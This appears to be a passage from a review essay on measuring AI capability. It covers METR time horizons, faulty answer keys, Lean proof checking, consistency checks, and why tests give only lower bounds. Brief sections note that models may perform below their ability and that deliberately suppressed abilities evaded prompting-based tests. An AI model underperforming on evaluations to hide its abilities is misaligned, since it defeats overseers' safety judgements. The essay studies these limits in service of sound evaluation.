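The estimate for Opus 4.6 was also sensitive to tasks that should have barely affected it. When Barry altered the data so that the model succeeded on every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. This happened because fewer failures on short tasks make the curve steeper, so it reaches 50% sooner, as the last row of the table shows. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Barry also left out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, and the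 50% horizon dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a handful of AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. Such measurements cannot serve as upper bounds in companies' safety decisions.

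### What new human baselines would cost

METR could restore the scale by adding longer tasks, but people would have to do each one. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each, with two people attempting every task. This would take 50 × 32 × 2 = 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars. The estimate excludes the cost of writing the tasks and of replacing anyone who fails.

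Long tasks are also hard to write. In METR's sense, the parts of a long task must depend on one another, as in debugging a complicated system where each repair reveals another fault. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could work on them at the same time.

METR has so far saved money by estimating how long some tasks take people instead of measuring it. In the January suite, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. So the times for the longest tasks, which matter most for assessing the best systems, are mostly informed guesses.

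### How accurate the human times are

Barry checked the estimates against measured times on tasks that had both. Judging by the measured times, about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. A task that METR lists at 12 hours could easily take 3 hours or 48. Single human attempts were not much better, with 80% within a factor of three.

Random errors of this size bias the longest listed times upward. If many tasks take about eight hours and their listed times scatter widely, the ones listed at 20 hours will mostly be overestimates. A system that solves them gets credit for longer tasks than it completed. Barry estimated that correcting for this would lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%. Barry rightly treats this estimate as very rough, because it comes from adding more noise to the data, measuring the effect and extrapolating back to zero noise.

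*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) examines another gap in the human times, which is that METR averages only the successful attempts. If one person finishes a task in three hours and two others give up after six, METR records three hours, which makes the task look easier than it was. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. Barry's correction lowers them, so the two may partly cancel out.

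ErnestScribbler also treated each human time as uncertain instead of exact, which widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. This modest increase accounts only for errors that differ from task to task. If the human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

The speed of progress is more certain than the horizons themselves. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor leaves their growth rate unchanged, but an error that grows with the length of the task would change it. For example, METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people. Those tasks would then look too short, and progress would be faster than the chart implies. ErnestScribbler could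 not test this with the public data and has asked METR for more.

The choice of tasks affects the growth rate more than errors in the human times do. When METR moved to the larger task suite in January, the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Barry, too, considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

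### Whether human time predicts an AI system's failures

Even perfect human times would be useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, analysed the results of 26 systems on the 228 tasks in METR's suite and found that human time predicts difficulty for AI well overall. It predicts difficulty better here than the human ratings in the previous section did on other kinds of task. Part of the reason may be the wide range of task lengths, since almost any measure would separate a ten-second task from a ten-hour one.

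METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. They estimated each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures across all the systems, then fitted a flexible curve, called a spline, relating difficulty to human time. They required only that difficulty not fall as human time rose.

The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was barely harder for AI systems than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves by fitting them to some task families and predicting the results on others. On average,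 the curves predicted better than the straight-line version on all twelve measures they used.

This changes little for current systems. The improvement came mainly from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems. The finding is more worrying for future systems, because nobody knew about the flat stretch until there were enough results on both sides of it. There may be another flat stretch beyond 30 hours, or a stretch where tasks suddenly become much harder, and fitting a straight line would not reveal either.

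A model's time horizon also does little to predict which tasks near that length it will fail. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and reports its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So for most of these tasks, "50%" does not describe GPT-5's chance of success. Its results were consistent on about two thirds of the tasks, but the time people needed did not predict which of these it would complete.

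Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the systems. They counted how often a system's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed. This happened in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if a task's human time fully determined the chance of success. So much of the apparent chance in the curve comes from differences between tasks that take people equally long. A user can discover some of these differences by trying a task more than once, if somebody can check the result.

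Horizons also differ from one kind of work to another, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Human time can also be only weakly related to AI success. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's work on questions about videos, where the two had a low correlation, and a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of workplace tasks.

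*WeirdML Time Horizons* reports a time horizon of about 38 hours for Opus 4.6 on a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, three times METR's figure, and 14.5 hours for GPT-5, about four times METR's figure. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to mathematical programming puzzles, therefore treats a time horizon as a summary of performance on one benchmark, and one that also depends on the choice of human baseline.

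Horizons in everyday work may be far shorter than those on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projected METR horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. The projections are estimated from scores on Epoch AI's capability index, so the comparison does not directly test METR's measurements. Some gap is also expected because METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic scorer. Employees also know their projects, so a job may take them much less time than it would take METR's contractors.

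Measured horizons can also underestimate what a system can do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* cites agents that wrote a web browser or a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than most people would have expected from the agents' measured horizons. These jobs were very precisely specified, which presumably mattered more than their length.

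### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title ends with "and are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than its earlier ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

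METR has therefore extended its scale beyond 16 hours, but it will have to keep doing so. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. If 50 tasks of 32 hours are long enough today, METR would need 50 tasks of 320 hours a year from now. At the same rates, two human attempts at each would take 32,000 hours and cost more than ten million dollars. Each attempt would last eight working weeks, during which the horizon would grow by about another 40%. METR can avoid this cost by estimating how long the tasks would take people, as it did for most of its long tasks in January, but then the times would not be based on people actually doing the tasks.

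Human working time therefore becomes an unreliable measure of difficulty earlier than the second premise suggests. People can do a 320-hour programming task, but researchers lack the money and time to watch them do it. The open Erdős problems that Epoch AI now uses as a benchmark have no human solution time to measure, because no person has solved them.

The update also covered work that depends on judgement. In one task, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Counting only the useful designs, however, does not distinguish near misses from worthless proposals. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

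A likely reason that models fall short on open-ended tasks is that their training relies on checkable answers, as described in the previous section. It can take months, for example, to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised by the shortfall and said that much more work is needed to understand it.

The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to where an AI system above human level will fail. Models that finish week-long programming tasks are still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which takes a person far less than a week. Whether a program could mark the answer may be a better guide.

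## Marking answers that people cannot check

A program can mark an answer only if somebody has told it what counts as right. The third premise is that people can no longer do this when the system giving the answers is better than they are, so nobody counts its failures.

In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, David Manheim imagines a researcher in 1970 who wants to track the progress of chess programs. A good one, Mac Hack VI, wins some tournaments but is no match for a grandmaster, so the researcher has grandmasters grade its moves. This works for decades, because programs that get better grades also win more games. By the late 1990s the method is failing, because the moves grandmasters prefer are no longer always the ones that win. Ten years later all the programs play better than any person, and the grades are meaningless, because a move with a low grade may be a blunder or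 may be one the grandmasters didn't understand.

In practice nobody had to rely on such grades, because chess programs can play each other. Manheim worries about fields where this is impossible and people still do the grading. When doctors think a medical system has recommended the wrong treatment, they count it as the system's mistake, whereas people now suspect that a grandmaster who dislikes a chess program's move is wrong.

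### What a faulty answer key does

Suppose 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong. A system that answers every question correctly scores 95%, so the test ranks it below a system that matches the whole key, errors included, and scores 100%. The second system could make the same errors as the key if it learned from texts that contain the same misconceptions.

A faulty key does even more damage when researchers use a test to look for failures, because the better the system, the larger the share of its apparent failures that are correct answers. Suppose a system really gets 1% of questions wrong, and its mistakes are unrelated to those in the key. It loses a mark on nearly all of the 5% of questions where the key is wrong and on 1% of the others, or about 6% in total. About five in six of these apparent failures are correct answers. For a system that gets 30% of questions wrong, the share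 is only about one in ten.

A recent test in theoretical physics ran into this difficulty. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and its answer is a number or sequence of numbers that nobody could guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 in a single run. At first it seemed to have got several more wrong, but when the specialists rechecked these problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and after they corrected them, Astra's answer was right in every case. The one problem it failed was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. No system solved it, and Chandra and colleagues admit that the solution involves some play on the terms of the question.

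The specialists could therefore recognise a correct answer that they had not produced themselves, which counts against the third premise for problems of this size. However, they looked for their errors only because the system disagreed with them. If a specialist and a system make the same mistake, nobody has a reason to recheck the answer, so rechecking disagreements can raise a system's score but never lower it. Shared mistakes are a real possibility here because some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems.

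*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how common faulty marking is. Physicists audited six widely used benchmarks, each working in their own subfield. Of the 308 errors classified, 194 were faults in the question or the reference solution, 95 were correct answers that the marking program had rejected, and only 19 were mistakes by the model. In one case, the program rejected a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. In another, the question did not specify which convention to use, although the choice changes the answer by a factor of four.

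After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, and from 32.3% to 87.5% on CritPt, a set of research-level challenges. The first increase is probably somewhat exaggerated because, to save effort, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. They removed the faulty ones, but any faulty question it had "passed" stayed in. The CritPt review avoided this bias by covering 56 of the 70 challenges regardless of how the model had done, though the two CritPt scores are based on slightly different sets of challenges.

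With most of the false failures gone, Ansari and colleagues could study the real ones. On 45 of the corrected questions, GPT-5.6 Sol still gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts. Sometimes it worked out everything it needed but answered a slightly different question. For example, it correctly found three factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals instead of the factors themselves. It also overlooked special cases that the question allowed, and applied published results where their conditions did not hold. These kinds of mistake suggest what a physicist should check in the model's answers, but they are not topics in physics, so they do not show which problems to keep away from the model.

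### Proving that a classifier beats its annotators

People's own imperfect answers are sometimes enough to show that a system is better than they are. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) proved a theorem about classification tasks in which annotators and a model each assign one label to every item and nobody knows the true labels. The theorem combines an upper bound on the average annotator's accuracy with a lower bound on the model's.

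Let there be K annotators, and let ℓᵢ be the label that annotator i gives. The upper bound on their average accuracy is

U = √( (1/K²) Σᵢ Σⱼ P(ℓᵢ = ℓⱼ) )

Xu and colleagues' upper limit on the annotators' average accuracy is the square root of their average rate of agreement, taken over all pairs of annotators, including each annotator paired with themselves. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues assume that if one annotator is right about an item, the others are no less likely than usual to be right about it. The chance that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies. Averaged over all pairs, this product is the square of the average accuracy, so that square cannot exceed the average rate of agreement.

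The lower bound on the model's accuracy is

L = P(ℓ_M = ℓ_G)

where ℓ_M is the model's label and ℓ_G is the annotators' combined label, such as their majority vote. Agreement with the majority understates the model's accuracy when the model is right and the majority is wrong. It overstates it when the model repeats the majority's mistake. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that where the majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the true label as any particular wrong one. Under this assumption, L cannot exceed the model's true accuracy.

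If L is greater than U, the model is more accurate than the average annotator. Suppose any two of ten annotators agree on 81% of items. If we also count each annotator's 100% agreement with themselves, the average agreement is 82.9%, so U is √0.829, or about 91%. A model that matches the majority vote on 94% of items must then be more accurate than the average annotator.

Researchers measure the two bounds on a sample of N items, so the bounds may be off. Xu and colleagues allow a margin t for each bound, and the chance that sampling error exceeds that margin is at most exp(−2Nt²). Their confidence in the result is 1 minus the sum of the two chances.

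They first checked their assumptions on two sets of 100 computer-generated images whose true labels they knew. Ten online workers said which colour or shape was most common in each image, and both assumptions held. They then applied the method to existing language benchmarks, using a tighter, approximate version of U that leaves out the self-pairs. One benchmark asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average annotator was right at most 87.9% of the time, and a model called SemBERT matched the majority on 91.9% of items, which gave a confidence of 99.99%. The best model also passed when classifying sentences into two categories of sentiment, but with a confidence of only 62%, and no model came close to passing when there were five grades of sentiment.

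The method fails when people share a mistake and the model has learned it from them. Suppose that on 80% of items all ten annotators are right, and on the other 20% six make the same mistake and four are right. Their average accuracy is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 88%. Their average agreement is 0.8 + 0.2 × (0.6² + 0.4²) = 90.4%, so U is about 95%. A model that always copies the majority has an L of 100%, so the method certifies it as better than the average annotator, even though it is right on only 80% of items and the average annotator is right on 88%.

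Xu and colleagues sensibly advise users to collect a few true labels to test the assumptions, but this is hard to do for tasks that nobody can check. Replacing the annotators with other judges does not remove the problem. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), which uses several evaluators to judge attempts at 82 open questions in mathematics and physics, warns that the evaluators may share errors, so their agreement does not show how often they accept wrong solutions. Even a valid certificate compares only averages, so it does not show which items the model gets wrong.

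### Contests between systems

Manheim notes that people know from contests that chess programs became wildly better than the best grandmasters only about a decade after Deep Blue. The results showed this without anyone having to judge individual moves.

Chess ratings use the same kind of curve as item response theory, with the opponent's rating in place of the task's difficulty. A player rated 200 points above another should take about 76% of the points in their games. These ratings rank the players but do not show how far the best program is from perfect play, or in which positions it goes wrong. If all the leading programs misjudge the same kind of position, none of them will exploit the others' mistake. Superhuman Go programs, for example, have lost to simple strategies that researchers designed to beat them.

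Contests also need a rule for deciding which system won. If two medical systems give different diagnoses, somebody still has to find out which is right.

### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, a program can mark proofs without an answer key. The kernel of the proof checker Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from the previous ones. Epoch AI marks solutions to its open Erdős problems this way (*FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). People then only have to check that the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof, expresses the problem.

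Written proofs by AI have needed this kind of check. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), DeepMind assessed 200 candidate solutions to Erdős problems and found only 6.5% meaningfully correct. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. The post advises readers to run some tests before relying on AI-written Lean code, and says that in many cases, including OpenAI's papers, nobody has done so systematically. Lean has also had a bug that affected the soundness of its kernel.

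A more persistent risk is that the formal statement does not mean what people think it means. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0. Karazoupis replaced the requirement that two primes add up to the target with the requirement that their sum minus the target equals 0. The primes 3 and 3 then meet the requirement for every even number from 6 upwards, so the altered version of the conjecture has a trivial proof, which passed all six kernel checks. The pair actually adds up to only one of the first 999,998 targets, the number 6.

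Karazoupis did this deliberately, but it also happens by accident. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of statistical theory with AI, produced three false target statements that survived several rounds of review by the AI. The AI kept failing to prove them and tried increasingly drastic rewrites until a person found counterexamples. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) distinguishes such mistranslations from cases where the original problem lacks detail or does not say what its author meant. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the problem's published wording was vague, so when a system called Aristotle solved it in January 2026, it was at first unclear whether Aristotle had solved the version that Erdős intended.

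The formal proof may also differ from the written proof that comes with it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this is true of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. Such a mismatch matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the written argument, but it does not cast doubt on the theorem, which needs only a correct formal statement and a proof that the kernel accepts. The formal proof can even correct an error in the written one. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a gap in ChatGPT's written proof that the mathematicians discovered only after Aristotle had finished the formal proof. When they translated the formal proof back into ordinary language, they found that Aristotle had repaired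 the gap.

The third premise is false for mathematical problems with a clear formal statement, because people can check that a solution is right even if they could never have found it. Few other fields have questions this precise. Nobody knows how to state formally that a patient received the best treatment or that a research project was worth doing.

### Later outcomes

Sometimes people only need to wait for the answer. Manheim imagines a system that detects cancer on scans where no radiologist can see it. Its score against the radiologists' labels goes down, because each early detection counts as a false alarm. A year later, some of these patients have tumours that doctors can see. Comparing the records would show that the system had been right, but Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone would check.

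People also change outcomes by acting on predictions. If a system predicts that a bridge will collapse within a year and engineers repair it, the bridge stands and the prediction looks wrong. In other cases, the outcome that would test the answer never occurs. When doctors reject a treatment that a system recommends, nobody learns whether it would have worked. A court that jails a suspect cannot find out whether the suspect would have committed a crime if released.

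It takes many outcomes to judge forecasts given as probabilities. If a system gives an event a 70% chance and the event does not happen, the forecast may still have been sensible. Researchers therefore use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. But researchers cannot score forecasts about 2040 until then, and by that time the system that made them will be long obsolete.

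### How consistency checks work

Testers can find some mistakes without knowing the right answers. They ask questions whose right answers must be related in a known way. If the system's answers are not related in that way, at least one of them is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) developed this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* for systems whose answers people cannot mark.

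Suppose a system gives a 70% probability that an event will happen and, asked separately, a 50% probability that it will not. The true probabilities add up to 100%, but these add up to 120%, so the two errors total at least 20 percentage points and at least one forecast is off by 10 or more. If the true chance of the event is 60%, each forecast is off by 10 points. If it is 70%, the first is right and the second is off by 20. If it is 20%, the errors are 50 and 30 points, for a total of 80. Checking whether the forecasts add up to 100% therefore gives a minimum for the total error but not a maximum, and it does not show which forecast is worse.

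### Tests on chess, forecasts and legal decisions

Fluri and colleagues tested the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any person. It rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They looked for pairs of positions that should have the same rating, and counted how often Leela's ratings differed:

| Check | Positions | Differed by more than 0.1 | Differed by more than 0.5 |
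|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move that Leela recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the sides of White and Black | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions are rare, but a beginner can recognise them. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put the chance at 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. Having Leela search eight times as many possible continuations reduced the number of contradictions by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. When Fluri and colleagues looked for bad cases, they found up to nine times as many large contradictions as in random positions.

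The forecasting tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were not superhuman but whose forecasts nobody could mark yet. A violation of consistency counted as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. When asked about an event and its negation, GPT-3.5 had strong violations in 52.6% of cases and GPT-4 in 10.9%. On Bayes' rule, which links the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A, GPT-4 still had strong violations in 58.8% of cases. Some of its predicted sports records got worse in later years, which is impossible for a record.

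In one of the legal tests, GPT-3.5 made bail decisions for 1,560 real suspects. Fluri and colleagues altered each criminal record to make it clearly better or clearly worse. In 78 cases (5%), GPT-3.5 denied bail on the original record but not on the worse one. A second test used a smaller model that predicts whether a court will find a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the model's prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed half of its predictions of no violation.

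All of these models except Leela are long out of date as examples of what AI can do. The chess result is the most relevant to systems above human level, because it shows that people can find mistakes in a system that none of them could beat. A contradiction also narrows the mistake down to one of the answers compared, which a contest or a certificate of average accuracy does not do.

### Later work on forecasting

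Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned the idea into a general score. They imagine a trader who bets against inconsistent forecasts. If a forecaster will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if an event happens, and 50 cents for one worth a dollar if it does not, the trader can sell both for $1.20 and will only ever have to pay out $1. Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee in a certain kind of betting market. For probabilities p for an event and q for its negation, this is

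V = −2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.5, V is about 0.043. Paleka and colleagues count a V of 0.01 or more as a failure, a threshold that corresponds to forecasts of 50% and 60%. By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed more than half of the negation checks.

They also tested whether consistency indicates accuracy, using questions whose outcomes were already known, and found that it did for some rules. Under one rule, the chance of P times the chance of Q given P must equal the chance of both. Violations of this rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions from news articles, so less consistent models tended to make worse forecasts. For the negation rule, the correlation was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second. Finding out which rules were informative required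 known outcomes, so anyone who applies the rules to distant forecasts, as in the 3,000 checks that Paleka and colleagues prepared on questions about the period to 2028, has to assume that the same rules will be informative there. Better models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation.

Newer models still contradict themselves. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a search engine and asked it for the probabilities of events and their negations, which should sum to 1. The mean squared gap between the sum and 1 was 0.047, or a typical gap of about 22 percentage points. The size of the gap can also depend on how researchers obtain the probability. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B violated the negation rule by an average of 0.12 when it stated a probability in words, and by 0.29 when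 the researchers calculated the probability from its first token.

### Why consistent answers can still be wrong

A consistency check compares a system's answers only with each other. If a system gives a candidate a 90% chance of winning, a 10% chance of not winning and an 80% chance of winning by five points, it passes the obvious checks, even if the candidate's true chance of winning is 30%. A chess program that misjudges a position in the same way however the board is rotated passes the rotation test. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who says 50% to every question passes the checks on negation and paraphrase, although these forecasts contain no information.

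More checks make such cheating harder because the system has to satisfy more rules at once, but satisfying one rule does not guarantee that it satisfies the others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering, strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the targeted rules, but it did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

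Yuan and colleagues explain why with a small example. A system gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These forecasts can't both be right, because any win by at least five points is also a win by at least one. The simplest repair is to set both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the repair makes the first forecast wrong when it had been exactly right, and the total error stays the same.

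Doing better requires working out which forecast has the better reasons behind it. Yuan and colleagues trained a model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise them together. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and removed 82–90% of the inconsistency, depending on the rule. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. The training used the outcomes of past events, so the method still needed known answers. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a finding that training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts makes it more consistent, even when consistency is not the goal. But making forecasts more consistent does not always make them more accurate. When Yuan and colleagues had an untrained model reconcile the forecasts, it removed every contradiction they measured, but the Brier score got 4% worse.

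## Why tests give a lower bound and no upper bound

Even when people can mark every answer correctly, a test score puts no upper bound on what a system can do. This fourth premise matters most to anyone who needs to know that a system cannot do something dangerous.

In the notation of the first section, testers measure p(t), the chance of success under the conditions they chose. Capability is p*(t), the chance of success under the best known conditions, so it is at least as high as p(t). A measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on capability, leaving aside sampling error and leaked answers. A thousand failures in a row would show that p(t) is very low, but p*(t) could still be high.

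An upper bound can also become false later. If someone writes better tools for a model next month, p*(t) rises even though the model has not changed. A lower bound stays valid because people can keep using a method that has worked.

### How much elicitation changes a result

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out a system's best performance. A single setting can greatly change the result. On *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 4 Carbon was almost perfect at mathematics and symbol manipulation with high reasoning effort, but far worse with low effort. Anyone who tested it only at low effort would have reported a serious weakness.

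Sometimes a better prompt is not enough to reveal what a model can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes experiments in which Hofstätter and colleagues tried to recover abilities that researchers had deliberately suppressed in language models. Prompting restored the abilities on multiple-choice questions, but one model recovered its ability to do a programming task only after further training. Testers who had tried only prompting would have wrongly concluded that the model could not do the task.

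*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites 2024 work by METR in which changing the elicitation made much more difference on some agentic tasks than changing the model version. The paper also illustrates how small shortfalls could compound. If nine features of a test each let a model show 95% of what it can do, and the losses multiply, the model shows only 0.95⁹, or 63%. At 90% each, it shows 39%. Real losses don't combine this neatly. For example, extra reasoning can partly make up for missing tools.

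Readers of published tests often cannot tell how much effort went into elicitation. Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluate language models. Of the papers on reasoning models whose full text they examined, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was switched on. Yet they estimate that about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. Such a paper may report a failure that changing one setting would have removed.

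If skilled testers spend weeks trying to get a system to do something and it never comes close, it probably can't do it. Failure at the easy steps is stronger evidence than failure at the whole task. The strength of the evidence also depends on how close the testers came to the best conditions, which they can't measure because nobody knows how well the system would do with an untried method. A model may also perform below its ability. The fourth premise is therefore correct if "upper bound" means a limit that a test has proved. Tests can still make an upper limit likely, but people have to judge how likely.

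### Mahran's theorem and the colour-blind examiner

Better elicitation changes what the system shows. Mahran's theorem is about a different limit, which is how much the examiner can see.

Suppose an examiner tests candidates' colour vision by holding up a red, green, blue or yellow card and asking for a matching card from the candidate's own set. The examiner cannot tell red from green but can distinguish every other pair of these colours. When holding up red, the examiner therefore accepts either a red or a green card.

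Mahran describes examiners and candidates, whether people or machines, by which inputs they confuse. A candidate is at least as sharp as the examiner if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the examiner can. Mahran also assumes that a candidate gives the same reply to any two inputs that look the same to it. The card test is an example of what Mahran calls an echo test, in which the examiner accepts any reply that looks identical to what the examiner sent.

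| Candidate's vision | Cards the candidate confuses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the examiner's | Red and green | Can pass |
| Full colour vision | None | Can pass |
| Sees red and green, but not blue and yellow, as different | Blue and yellow | Fails on blue or yellow |
| Sees no colours | All four | Fails on at least two cards |

A candidate who confuses blue and yellow gives the same reply to both. The examiner accepts only blue for blue and only yellow for yellow, so one of the replies must be wrong, and the candidate fails despite being able to tell red from green, which the examiner cannot do. A candidate with full colour vision can always give an acceptable reply, but so can one who shares the examiner's colour-blindness, and the examiner cannot tell these two candidates apart.

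After showing every card, the examiner knows that a candidate who passed is at least as sharp as the examiner, but not whether the candidate is sharper. Mahran proves that no other test this examiner can grade would reveal more. Any candidate at least as sharp as the examiner can tell inputs apart well enough to pass every such test that has acceptable answers. A sharper examiner could learn more, but harder questions from the same examiner would not help. Barnett and Thiergart had already argued in 2024 that evaluations give only lower bounds, because testers may not have elicited everything a system can do. In Mahran's model, evaluations give only lower bounds however good the elicitation is.

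A candidate with a blind spot might pass by guessing. Suppose a candidate who confuses blue and yellow hands back blue with probability λ and yellow otherwise. The chance of passing on both cards is λ(1 − λ), which is at most a quarter. If the examiner shows each card five times, the chance of passing every time is at most 1 in 4⁵, or about one in a thousand.

Mahran's own example is closer to the way people test AI systems. A worked solution has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible solutions. A judge who reads only the final answer can distinguish just ten. This judge will catch a model that misreads every 8 as a 3, but cannot tell a model that follows the reasoning from one that ignores it. Adding a judge who checks only whether the reasoning is valid would let the pair distinguish all 20, while adding another who reads only final answers would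 not help. Like the first judge, benchmarks such as FrontierMath score only the final answer.

The theorem is about discrimination, the ability to tell inputs apart, not competence. A candidate could pass the card test by handing back an exact copy of each card, without knowing the name of any colour. A system must tell two questions apart if they need different answers, but it can do so without knowing either answer. Mahran accepts that a system able to repeat its prompt word for word already tells all prompts apart, so its mistakes are generally failures of competence. Language models can repeat most prompts of ordinary length word for word, so the half of the theorem that exposes weak candidates is of little use in testing them.

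That half also assumes that the examiner tests everything. A candidate who confuses two cards is certain to fail only if the examiner shows both. An examiner can easily show four cards, but nobody can try every possible prompt, and Mahran does not work out how many prompts it would take to find a pair that a model confuses. The other half shows only that a sharper candidate could pass unnoticed, not whether a real system could work out the necessary replies.

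Examiners can also use tools or visible results to check work they couldn't judge by themselves. A mathematician can use Lean to check a proof that is too long to judge unaided, and a security tester can see that an attack has worked without understanding how. For tasks like these, the main obstacle to an upper bound is elicitation. Mahran's obstacle matters more when people judge quality by reading, as they do with research plans or philosophical arguments.

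### Safety cases that rest on inability

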